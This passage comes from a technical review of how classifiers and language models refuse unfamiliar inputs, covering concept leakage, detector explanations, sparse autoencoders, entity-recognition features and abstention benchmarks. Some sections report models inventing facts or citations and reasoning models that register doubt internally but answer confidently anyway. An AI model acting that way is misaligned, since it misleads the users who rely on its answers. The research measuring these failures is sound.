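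The swaps also revealed a detector problem that a refusal could catch. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five detectors gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 for grey legs, and the model mistook the bird for a shiny cowbird. Across the test images, predictions were less accurate when the detectors disagreed more.

These tests used only known classes, and the detectors may agree for a reason that would be bad for refusal. The true attributes almost determine the species, since a head that received them was right 99.5% of the time. A detector could therefore recognise the species first and then output that species' usual attributes, and any detector that did this would pass the swap test.

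In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this behaviour. They generated 38,400 realistic pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown, and used automatic and human checks to remove faulty ones. When shown the altered blue jay, a concept bottleneck model still reported a blue crown and every other attribute of an ordinary blue jay. They conclude that the models they tested infer attributes from the class instead of finding them in the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) likewise found that detectors use parts of the image outside the attribute's own region, even in datasets that offer no useful shortcut.

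This is more serious for refusal than for classification. If the detector gives a raccoon all of a cat's attributes, nothing looks unusual, and neither FERL's second score nor a comparison with known classes gives a reason to refuse it. FERL's results suggest that the problem is only partial. Its detector had no examples of the held-out classes, yet the attribute probabilities separated unseen animals from known ones with an AUROC of 86% to 88%. On birds, where the classes are more alike, the AUROC was 68% to 71%, which fits the objection better.

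### Replies to the objection

Better training might prevent leakage. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained a detector with five heads at once and randomly hid some attributes from each, to make a private code with any one head less useful. At a tenth of the normal weight on attribute labels, accuracy after swapping rose from 26% to 49%. At a hundredth, it rose only from 21% to 27%, with large differences between pairs. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, encouraging models to differ did not increase leakage and may have reduced it slightly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no sign of leakage in its own design but strong leakage in a "label-free" model, which gets its attributes without human labels.

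Attributes can be untrustworthy even when the leakage score is low. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored close to zero because it predicted the class from the image rather than from its attributes. Its explanation could therefore describe the animal accurately but have nothing to do with the decision.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues instead, in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, that some leakage is useful. Lists of attributes are usually incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else must be inaccurate. With only 22 bird attributes, a model without leakage labelled 47.6% of images correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed features reached 73.3% and detected the named attributes about as well. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important inputs, nearly as many as two models without leakage shared.

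The second model needed suitable training to achieve this, including a penalty for labelling an image wrongly after someone had corrected all its attributes. This penalty encouraged the model to use the named attributes where they helped. Unnamed features could help with refusal because they might respond to a raccoon's mask when "black mask" is not on the list, but the model could not then name what was unusual. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may be unsafe when the inputs change and does not try to address this.

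In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to bird photographs and let an expert correct the attributes. In models with leakage, accuracy on noisy images stayed well below accuracy on clear ones even after the expert corrected every attribute, because the noise had also distorted the unnamed information that the head used. A simple concept bottleneck model did not have this problem, because correcting all its attributes replaced everything its head used.

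The proposed remedy, MixCEM, multiplies the unnamed information for an attribute by $1 - H(p)$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits of the attribute's probability $p$. The factor is 0.92 at $p = 0.99$ and zero at $p = 0.5$, so less unnamed information gets through when the detector's prediction is uncertain. This works for noise because predictions became noticeably less certain on noisy images, and the same uncertainty could serve as a signal to refuse. It would not help when a detector assigns 99% probability to a blue crown on a yellow-crowned jay.

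## Explaining refusals made by a separate detector

PIP-Net and FERL refuse an input using the same parts or rules that they use to classify it. More often, a developer adds a separate detector, such as an energy score with a threshold, to an ordinary classifier. Suppose such a system refuses a raccoon that its classifier labelled "cat". A standard explanation of the label would highlight the whiskers and pointed ears, which are evidence for "cat" but don't explain the refusal.

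In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) found that concepts that captured nearly all of a classifier's accuracy captured only about two thirds of the performance of an energy detector attached to it. They then developed a way to learn concepts that explain both the classifier and the detector.

### Concepts that reproduce a detector's decisions

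In this method, a concept is a direction in the feature space of one of the classifier's late layers. That layer produces a feature vector for each image patch, and the dot product of this vector with the concept's direction is the patch's concept score. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance, so people name them afterwards by looking at the highest-scoring patches, as they do with prototypes.

To test whether a set of concepts is sufficient, Choi and colleagues reduce each image to its concept scores. A small network then rebuilds the features from those scores and passes them to the rest of the classifier and to the detector. The measure they call detection completeness compares the AUROC of the rebuilt detector with that of the original:

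$$\eta = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{concepts}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

If the original detector has an AUROC of 90% and the rebuilt one has 80%, the completeness is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Classification completeness is the corresponding ratio for accuracy.

A complete set of concepts is still little help to a reader if accepted and refused images have similar scores. The second measure, concept separability, is therefore

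$$J = (\mu_{in} - \mu_{out})^\top S_w^{-1} (\mu_{in} - \mu_{out})$$

where $\mu_{in}$ and $\mu_{out}$ are the average concept scores of accepted and refused images, and $S_w$ describes how much the scores vary within each group. The groups follow the detector's decisions, right or wrong, because the aim is to explain the detector.

Training rewards both properties, along with correct labels and concepts that match similar-looking patches. It also penalises differences between each image's original score and its score from the rebuilt detector. Without this penalty, the rebuilt detector could match the original's AUROC while refusing different images.

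The experiments used a classifier of 50 kinds of animal with an accuracy of 92%. For training, Choi and colleagues supplied 30,000 images containing none of those animals as sample unknowns. These are the detection completeness scores when the unfamiliar test images were photographs of places:

| Detector | Concepts learned for the classifier only | Concepts learned for both |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.77 | 0.96 |
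| ODIN (softmax with rescaled logits and slightly altered inputs) | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Energy | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Classification completeness stayed at 0.98 or above, so the added requirements did not make the concepts worse at explaining labels. Separability also improved, but it is unclear by how much. The paper reports separability relative to the classifier-only concepts, so those concepts should score zero, but it lists their scores as 0.44 to 0.69. Pushing separability too far made concepts harder to name, because few patches matched them closely.

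The method finds the concepts that matter most for one class by computing each concept's Shapley value, which is the average amount the concept adds to completeness when it joins each possible subset of the others. Suppose "skin" alone gives a completeness of 0.5, "sea" alone gives 0.3, and both together give 0.7. Skin adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its value is 0.45. Sea's value is 0.25.

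The main example uses images that the classifier labelled "dolphin". Two of the key concepts for the energy detector were "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". The explanation compares an image's concept scores with the average for correctly accepted dolphins. Accepted images had a pattern of scores similar to this average, while refused images had a very different one.

Choi and colleagues suggest that users can check whether these concepts match human intuition. The sea is a sensible clue, but it is also background, so this detector might refuse a dolphin in a concrete pool. The explanation could lead a user to suspect this and test it, which would be hard with only an energy score.

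Explanations can also help locate the cause of an error. The detector accepted one photo from the places collection as a collie because the photo scored as high on "furry dog skin" as real collies do, and it did contain such fur. The detector refused a photo of a horse, a known class, because the classifier had labelled it "collie" and the photo did not fit the collie pattern. In that case the classifier needed more varied pictures of horses. Choi and colleagues report that classifier mistakes were the most common cause of detector failures.

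The method needs sample unknowns, but heavily altered training images worked almost as well as a separate collection, with a completeness of 0.94 for the energy detector. A more serious limitation is that the unfamiliar test images were of places, scenes and textures, so the results don't show whether the concepts would explain the refusal of a new animal. Choi and colleagues did not run a user study, which they argue would be hard to design because a few examples may not reveal whether a person understands the full range of inputs that the detector accepts.

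### Counterfactuals and semifactuals

Concept scores describe how an input differs from accepted ones, but not how much it would have to change. For that, Artelt and colleagues use the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, known as a counterfactual. They find it by solving

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x' - x \rVert_1 \qquad \text{subject to } r(x') \ge \theta$$

Here $x$ is the refused input, $x'$ is the changed version, $r$ is the system's certainty, and $\theta$ is the lowest certainty it accepts. Minimising the sum of the absolute changes to all the features favours changing only a few.

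A semifactual gives a large change after which the system would still refuse. For example, "even if the tail had been shorter, the system would have refused to answer." Artelt and Hammer find one by minimising

$$\begin{aligned}\ell(x') = {}& C_1 \max(r(x') - \theta, 0) + C_2 \max(r(x) - r(x'), 0) \\ &+ C_3 \max(n - \mu, 0) - C_4 \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 + C_5 k\end{aligned}$$

The constants $C_1$ to $C_5$ weight the five terms. The first term penalises changes that lead to acceptance, and the second penalises changes that make the system less certain. The third applies when the number of changed features $n$ exceeds a limit $\mu$. The fourth rewards large changes. The last penalises the $k$ changed features that earlier semifactuals for the same input already used, so that the user receives several different semifactuals.

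Suppose a cat detector uses only weight and tail length. Cats average 4 kg and 28 cm, with standard deviations of 1 kg and 2 cm. If an animal is $a$ standard deviations from the average weight and $b$ from the average tail length, its certainty is $1/(1 + a^2 + b^2)$, and the system accepts the animal if its certainty is at least 0.2. A raccoon weighing 7 kg with a 30 cm tail has $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, so its certainty is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the system rejects it.

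With changes measured in standard deviations, the counterfactual reduces $a$ to $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ and leaves the tail unchanged. Changing the tail slightly too would add more to the total change than it would remove from the change in weight. For the semifactuals, we assume that $\mu = 1$ and that the penalties are strong enough to act as firm rules.

| | Weight | Tail | Certainty | Result |
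|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 7 kg | 30 cm | 0.09 | Refused |
| Counterfactual | 5.7 kg | 30 cm | 0.20 | Accepted |
| First semifactual | 1 kg | 30 cm | 0.09 | Refused |
| Second semifactual | 7 kg | 26 cm | 0.09 | Refused |

The first semifactual is true but misleading. It suggests that weight did not matter, although weight was the main reason for the refusal and the system would accept any weight between about 2.3 and 5.7 kg. The formula yields it because 1 kg is a very large change that is equally unusual. The second semifactual is more useful, since it correctly suggests that the tail was not the problem. Artelt and Hammer mention a related danger, that someone could use semifactuals to convince people that nothing they do would change a decision.

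### How often the explanations found the cause

To test explanations against a known cause, these researchers added random noise to 30% of the features in four datasets on wine, breast cancer, liver disease and prenatal screening. They then explained the refusals of inputs that the system refused only after the noise was added, and counted how many of the noisy features each explanation included.

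Artelt and colleagues explained the refusals of their prototype classifier under three measures of certainty. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* extends this to any classifier. The method generates inputs close to the refused one, records which of them the detector would refuse, fits a small decision tree to the results, and computes a counterfactual from the tree.

| Explanation | Noisy features found, four datasets | Found on breast cancer data | Features changed there, out of 30 |
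|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, relative similarity | 96–100% | 99% | 12.7 |
| Counterfactual, distance to class boundary | 45–72% | 45% | 4.2 |
| Counterfactual, class probability | 75–100% | 100% | 26.0 |
| Nearest accepted training example | 100% | 100% | 30.0 |
| Counterfactual from a decision tree | 4–50% | 16–23% | 0.5–1.3 |
| Semifactual | 8–21% | 8–9% | About 1 |

The share of noisy features found is a generous measure, because it doesn't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant ones. The nearest accepted training example scores 100% by changing everything. Changing 26 of 30 features at random would find about 87%, so the 100% for class probability is not much of an achievement. The results for relative similarity and boundary distance are more convincing, because random choices would find only about 42% and 14%. (Most of the counts in the last column come from refusals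 without added noise, so these comparisons are rough.)

The decision-tree method gives much shorter explanations but misses most of the causes. With a random forest on the breast cancer data, its counterfactuals changed 0.52 features on average, so at least 48% of the counterfactuals changed nothing. The tree can also be a poor copy of the detector, and in the worst case it reproduced only 31% of the refusals it was supposed to explain.

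Semifactuals should avoid the cause of the refusal, so they should include few of the noisy features. The reported rate of 8% to 9% doesn't show that they avoid it, because an explanation that changes about one feature in 30 would rarely include the cause anyway. Choosing features at random would find about 4% of the noisy features on the breast cancer data, or 12% if all three semifactuals for an input count together. The semifactuals also failed to meet their own conditions in up to 60% of cases, depending on the dataset and classifier.

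In *I do not know! but why?*, Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2023) later combined the decision-tree approach with conformal refusal to produce both kinds of explanation, and tested the combination on six datasets. The three earlier papers all say it is unclear whether such explanations are useful to people, and call for a user study.

### When the nearest accepted input is a different object

When a blood test is noisy, a doctor can use a counterfactual to see which value is unusual and measure it again. The patient still belongs to a known class, as did every input in the noise experiments.

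When the input belongs to an unknown class, the same explanation can be true of the detector but absurd as advice. The system would accept the raccoon as a cat if it weighed 5.7 kg, but it would still be a raccoon, so the label would be wrong. The counterfactual is useful to a developer because it shows a weakness in the detector, but it could mislead the shelter's staff.

Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2023), in *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples*, build a counterfactual for an unfamiliar input in two steps. In their example, a classifier that has learned red triangles and blue circles receives a purple hexagon. The first step changes the colour to give a blue hexagon, which is unfamiliar only in its shape. The second changes the shape to give a blue circle. The blue circle is a different object from the original, but the two steps show that the hexagon's colour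 and shape were both unfamiliar.

Their method divides the features into those that help to distinguish the known classes and those that don't, then adjusts each group in a separate step to make it more typical of the training data. A large change in one step indicates that its group made the input unfamiliar. They report more realistic counterfactuals than earlier methods, but their experiments used tables of measurements, where "typical" is easier to define than in photographs.

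In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) generate several altered versions of each anomalous image, all of which the detector treats as normal. Having several versions makes it easier to see when an image is unusual in more than one way. For a raccoon, one version might remove the mask and another the ringed tail. These versions are best read as a list of differences from known animals, not as raccoons the system should accept.

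*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) uses real training images as counterfactuals. These change the predicted class, not the decision to refuse. The detector finds the nearest training examples that the network assigns to other classes, averages the distances to them, and divides that average by the input's distance from the overall training average. It refuses when the result is small, because unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to the boundaries between classes.

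In one case, a network that had learned the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3. The explanation showed the nearest 3s, which did not look much like the 8, and the nearest examples of other digits. The 8 was closer to the 2s than to the 3s. A person can see from these examples that none of the known digits fits well, and the explanation doesn't have to suggest that an 8 could become a 3. But at the usual threshold the detector wrongly accepted 44% of the unknown digits, and users would see explanations for those only if the system also showed them with accepted answers. Stoica and colleagues have not tested the display with users.

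### The argument that an added detector cannot know the limits of a model

All these methods explain why a detector refused, but they don't show whether the classifier would have been wrong. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argued in *Exactness at Inference* that a detector added to a trained network cannot, in general, determine this. Whether the training data settle the answer to a new input depends on the rule that generated the data. Common detectors measure distance from the training examples or disagreement among several networks, and neither measurement includes that rule.

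In one experiment, networks were trained on the function $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$ at points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and tested at points up to 4 units away. The function repeats whenever $u = x^2 + y^2$ increases by $2\pi$, or about 6.28, and the training points cover values of $u$ from 1 to 4.84. At a distance of 2.8, $u$ is 7.84, which is equivalent to 1.56, so the training data already contain the answer. At a distance of 2.4, $u$ is 5.76, which has no equivalent in the training range. The training data therefore determine the answer at the further point but not at the nearer one.

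The answers were settled for 56.3% of the distant test points. On average, these settled points lay further from the training data than the other test points did (1.16 against 0.82), and a group of six networks disagreed more about them. Distance and disagreement therefore did worse than guessing at finding the points whose answers were not settled, with AUROCs of 31% and 33%. A search over formulas recovered the exact function and answered the settled points almost perfectly.

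This shows that distance can rank inputs in the wrong order, but for these networks the detector was still right to refuse both the settled points and the others. The six networks' average error was 4.43 on the settled points and 4.21 on the others. The function stays between −1 and 1, so always answering zero would have been more accurate. Rocha and colleagues count refusals of the settled points as false because a different model could have answered them.

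Their finding about disagreement is more damaging, because disagreement was only about a quarter of the actual error. Anyone who read it as an estimate of the error would have trusted the networks far too much. A refusal threshold does not require an accurate estimate, however. Disagreement only has to be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

The example also differs from the problem of unknown classes, because every point has a correct value of the function, whereas a raccoon has no correct label among dog, cat and bird. The detector has to flag the animal as none of the three, and distance helps if unknown animals look different from known ones.

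Stoica and colleagues tested their detector on a network that had learned 200 ImageNet classes. On a varied collection of web photographs, the detector had an AUROC of 99.6% and wrongly accepted 1.6% of the images. On new classes chosen to resemble the known ones, its AUROC was 80.6% and it wrongly accepted 74% of the images. The other eight detectors in the comparison wrongly accepted between 66% and 84% of the images from these similar classes.

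An added detector can thus work very well without containing the rule behind the data, which contradicts the strongest version of the argument. The results for similar classes support a weaker version, that a detector with a good score on one kind of unfamiliar input may still be unable to predict where its classifier will fail. This agrees with Garov and Chaudhuri's proof that no detector can handle every possible unknown.

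Rocha and colleagues propose replacing added detectors with models that find and execute exact rules, but nobody has an exact rule for recognizing a cat in a photograph. Such models can also treat a wrong rule as exact. When the researchers removed the sine function from the search options, the search returned a wrong formula that still beat its rivals by a clear margin. Only the formula's poor fit to the training data revealed the error.

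## Reading unfamiliarity from a network's internal features

The GHOST score can identify which of a network's features were unusual, but somebody still has to work out what each one responds to. There may be no simple answer because a single feature often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's features into a longer list of new features, only some of which are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each new feature stands for one thing a person can name.

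### Training a top-k sparse autoencoder

Developers first freeze the classifier, so that nothing in it changes, and run the training images through it. They store the activations of one layer, which are the numbers that the layer produces for each image. The autoencoder then learns to rebuild each list of activations $a$ from a sparse code $z$:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}\,a) \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,z$$

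The matrix $W_{enc}$ gives every feature a value, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. If five features have values of 5.1, 0.4, 3.2, 0.9 and 2.0 and $k$ is 2, only the 5.1 and the 3.2 remain. $W_{dec}$ then turns the remaining values back into activations. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the reconstruction error $\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2$. Because so few features are active for each image, a feature is most useful if it captures a pattern that recurs in many images. But that pattern may be one that nobody can name, because the loss measures only reconstruction error.

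The features are named afterwards. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues automated this step for their method, SAID, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (July 2026). For each feature, they find the training images that activate it most strongly and show them to GPT-5.5, which accepts both images and text. The model describes in one sentence what the images have in common, such as "giant pandas" or "grid or mesh-like patterns".

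Some of these features correspond to sensible categories. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on all 40 layers of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and checked whether the ImageNet classes that activate a feature form a natural group in a standard hierarchy of concepts. Of 491,520 features, 479 matched a group almost exactly, including whales, woodwind instruments and warships. Only six of 491,520 random directions did, and none of the network's 61,440 original numbers did. The matching features were still only about one in a thousand, and many of the others respond to a single class or to a jumble of dissimilar ones.

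A sparse code can also lose information. When Olson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sparse features instead of DINOv2's original activations, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 63.4% on pencil sketches but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on artistic renditions.

### How SAID scores an image

SAID trains a separate autoencoder for each of several layers. It encodes all the training images and stores the average code $\mu_{c,l}$ of every class $c$ at every layer $l$. For a new image, the classifier first predicts a class $\hat c$. SAID then measures how closely the direction of the image's code matches that of the class average, and takes the mean over the layers $L$:

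$$s_l = \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l \rVert\, \lVert \mu_{\hat c,l} \rVert} \qquad S = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} s_l$$

A high $S$ means the image is familiar, and the system refuses when $S$ is below a threshold $\tau$. $S$ is a distance score like those described earlier, computed on sparse features.

Suppose a late layer has features for whiskers, pointed ears, floppy ears, beaks and dark eye patches, and the average code for cats is (4, 3, 0, 0, 0). A new cat with the code (5, 3, 0, 0, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to that average. A raccoon that the classifier labels "cat" has the code (3, 2, 0, 0, 6), and its similarity is $18/(7 \times 5) = 0.51$. An early layer that responds mostly to fur might give both animals a similarity of 0.95. Averaging the two layers' similarities gives 0.97 for the cat and 0.73 for the raccoon, so a threshold of 0.85 separates them.

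The raccoon would pass if the autoencoder had no feature for dark eye patches. This could easily happen, because the autoencoder trains only on known classes, and perhaps none of the shelter's dogs, cats or birds had such patches. The code would then be (3, 2, 0, 0, 0), with a similarity of 1.00.

Cosine similarity also ignores how strong the features are. A picture with only a faint trace of whiskers and ears, coded as (0.3, 0.2, 0, 0, 0), is just as much like a cat by this measure. Karmacharya and colleagues still found that cosine similarity worked best of the measures they tried. They suggest that the pattern of active features matters more than their strength.

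### SAID's results on ImageNet

The main tests use two networks trained on ImageNet, a vision transformer and the convolutional ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC for SAID and for one strong competitor on each network. The competitors are RMDS, a modified Mahalanobis distance, and ViM, which combines a reconstruction error with the logits.

| Unfamiliar images | Transformer, SAID | Transformer, RMDS | ResNet-50, SAID | ResNet-50, ViM |
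|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (new classes similar to the known ones) | 72.6% | 72.6% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| NINCO | 87.3% | 87.2% | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 96.4% | 96.1% | 92.0% | 88.4% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 92.9% | 92.2% | 87.5% | 89.7% |
| Textures | 95.3% | 89.3% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.6% | 91.4% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Pictures of clothing | 98.2% | 91.9% | 99.6% | 97.7% |
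| Medical images of COVID-19 | 98.1% | 91.6% | 97.6% | 98.3% |
| **Average** | **92.4%** | **89.0%** | **89.6%** | **89.3%** |

On the transformer, SAID has the best average of the eight methods tested. Its average FPR95 is 26.4%, and the next best is 33.9%. But nearly all of its lead over RMDS comes from textures, digits, clothing and medical images, which look nothing like ordinary photographs of objects. On the other four collections, SAID averages 87.3% and RMDS 87.0%. On SSB-Hard, the closest of these tests to the raccoon, SAID wrongly accepted 83.8% of the images at the usual threshold.

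On ResNet-50, SAID and ViM perform almost equally, with ViM slightly better on FPR95 (29.3% against 30.5%). The largest logit, which needs no autoencoder, reached 72.5% on SSB-Hard with this network, eight points above SAID. The comparison doesn't include GHOST or COSTARR.

Part of SAID's advantage comes from using several layers. Adding earlier layers to the last one raised its AUROC on every collection, but a nearest-neighbour score gained more from the same change. SAID still did better overall, and it stores only one average for each class in each layer instead of a large set of examples.

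Early layers were best at separating textures and images with added noise or blur, while the last layer was best for NINCO and artistic renditions. Karmacharya and colleagues count it as a success when SAID flags blurred or redrawn images of known classes, and SAID had the highest average AUROC on these images too. If a shelter's classifier still labels blurred dogs correctly, flagging those images would cause needless refusals.

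### Whether the labels explain the score

SAID does not use the features' names in its calculation, so swapping all the names would not change any image's score or which images it refuses.

They could still help to explain a score, because cosine similarity is an exact sum of contributions from each feature. In the raccoon example, whiskers contribute 12/35 and pointed ears 6/35. The dark eye patches add nothing to the sum, but they lengthen the code from 3.6 to 7. Without them the similarity would have been 1.00, so they account for the whole drop to 0.51. The staff could then see why the system refused the animal, provided the feature is named correctly.

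Karmacharya and colleagues tested whether the labels of the most active features fit the image. They took 200 images of known classes, 200 of new classes and 200 with a covariate shift, and listed the three most active features at each layer. They then used GPT-5.5 to judge whether each label could apply to the image. The labels fitted known images more often than either kind of unfamiliar image, and the gap was larger in later layers.

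This shows that the labels carry some information about the images, but it is weaker evidence that they explain refusals. GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged the labels, and its instructions were to reject a label only when it clearly did not fit. A mismatch can also come from a badly named feature. If pandas were the only training animals with dark eye patches, the feature that detects the patches would get the label "giant pandas". The judge would then mark that label as wrong for a raccoon, even though the feature had found what was unusual about the animal.

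The list of active features is also long. The transformer's autoencoders have 2,048 features and keep 128 or 384 of them for every image, depending on the layer, so the top three are at most about 2% of those behind the score. Detection improved as $k$ increased and levelled off only beyond 448, so it works best with far more features than people can read. Choi and colleagues measured how much of their detector's performance a few concepts can reproduce. Karmacharya and colleagues did not do this for SAID's named features, so they have not yet shown that the labels explain its score.

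### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In language models, researchers have also changed features to see whether the model still answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* with Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, using existing autoencoders for every layer.

They first asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between. For every feature, they compared how often it was active on the last piece of known names and of unknown names. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would have a separation score of 0.75. To find features that work for names in general, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the four entity types.

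The features that best distinguished known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training, the features for unknown names were active more often and those for known names less often, as expected.

The researchers changed a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations while it processed the name. They tested this on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every question, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about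 a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it gave false details when the "known" feature was strengthened.

The same features could make the model decline a question about a famous player. They appear to work by changing how much later parts of the model attend to the name. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced that attention, which makes facts about the person harder to retrieve.

These experiments give better evidence than a feature's label, because they show that the feature affected refusals. However, the changes were very large, about twice the normal size of the activations, and the effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they may have counted as refusals some replies that began like one but then answered the question.

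### Whether declining is the default

According to Anthropic's 2025 account of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead the model to decline are active by default whenever a user asks a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates recognition features, which suppress the refusal, and the model answers "basketball". An unfamiliar name leaves the default features active, so the model apologises and declines.

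This suggests how a model can invent an answer about somebody it recognises. Asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper by other people. The researcher's name activated recognition features, which weakened the refusal even though the model lacked the specific fact. Strengthening those features for an obscure name also produced invented answers. But the changes again had to be very strong, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, so the account is probably incomplete.

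Not all models fit this pattern. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 784 factual questions. It answered 30% correctly, answered 51% incorrectly and declined 19%. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts and got 102 of them wrong. When asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards, for example, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner.

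Kazei concludes that answering is the default in this model, and that a sign of recent events triggers refusal. A top-k autoencoder that used 50 of 32,768 features at a time supports this reading. It had a feature that was active on every refusal, but none that marked answers as invented.

Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like the Anthropic account. It declined 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Almost all of these questions mention a year, so the date alone might have triggered the refusals here too. The results on PopQA, a separate collection of factual questions, are stronger evidence, since Llama declined 63% of the questions and Qwen declined 2%. Kazei thinks the default depends on the later stages of training, since Llama's developers trained it to decline questions it had been getting confidently wrong. The evidence for Llama is only behavioural,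 because the autoencoder analysis covered only Qwen.

The Qwen experiments also suggest that a "refusal feature" may control how a reply begins rather than whether the model has the fact. Kazei strengthened the feature on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, and all 30 replies became likely to open with words such as "As of". Only about a third of the replies to such questions ended as refusals, because the model often continued "As of 2024..." and gave an answer. Forcing the model to write those opening words, without changing any activation, had the same effect. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left at least 93% of correct answers intact.

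### Missing knowledge and unfamiliar inputs

The question about the 1968 award is an ordinary sentence, similar to many others in the training data, and it has a correct answer. The model is missing one fact, but the input is not OOD, unlike a raccoon, which belongs to none of the known classes. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could work perfectly and still accept the award question. It might also reject a question about Michael Jordan written in an odd mixture of symbols, although the model could have answered it.

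The entity features fall between these cases. They respond to unfamiliar names, including misspelled ones, but Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as "unknown" when the model failed to recall facts about it, not when the name was absent from the training data. Recognising a name also does not guarantee that the model knows a particular fact about it, as Haiku's false citation showed.

Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers directly. The best one in a small Gemma chat model was also active on news reports of undisclosed or unexplained events. It separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 73.2%, which is useful but far too weak to rely on.

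Such signals need a further check, because the wording of a question can itself reveal that it is hard. Kazei trained one simple classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct, and others to predict this from features of the question alone. On PopQA, the activations added 24.9 percentage points of accuracy with Llama 3.2 3B, but only 4.4 with Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 with a Qwen model more than twice as large. Whether a network's internal state contains a usable warning seems to depend more on its training than on its size.

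A question can also be unanswerable for everyone because the problem lies in the input, as with the blurred photograph. Suppose a shelter worker asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. More training data would not supply the answer, and the right response is to ask for the weight.

### How often language models abstain

The dosage question is adapted from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. It sorts the reasons to abstain into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the model's information is out of date, the answer is a matter of opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear.

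The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. This share ranged from nearly all on one set of questions with no known answer to almost none on a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, as versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it improved their accuracy. The models often filled in details missing from the question.

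The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally detect when a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, instructions describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models. The leading models in those tests, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and the automatic judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so the results are a poor guide to the exact rates for today's models.

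Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested newer models on things that do not exist. They recombined parts of real names and technical terms to make 62,411 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and removed any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any reply that did not abstain counted as a hallucination. These are the rates for a sample of about 1,000 invented terms:

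| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "When did it originate?" | "Where?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

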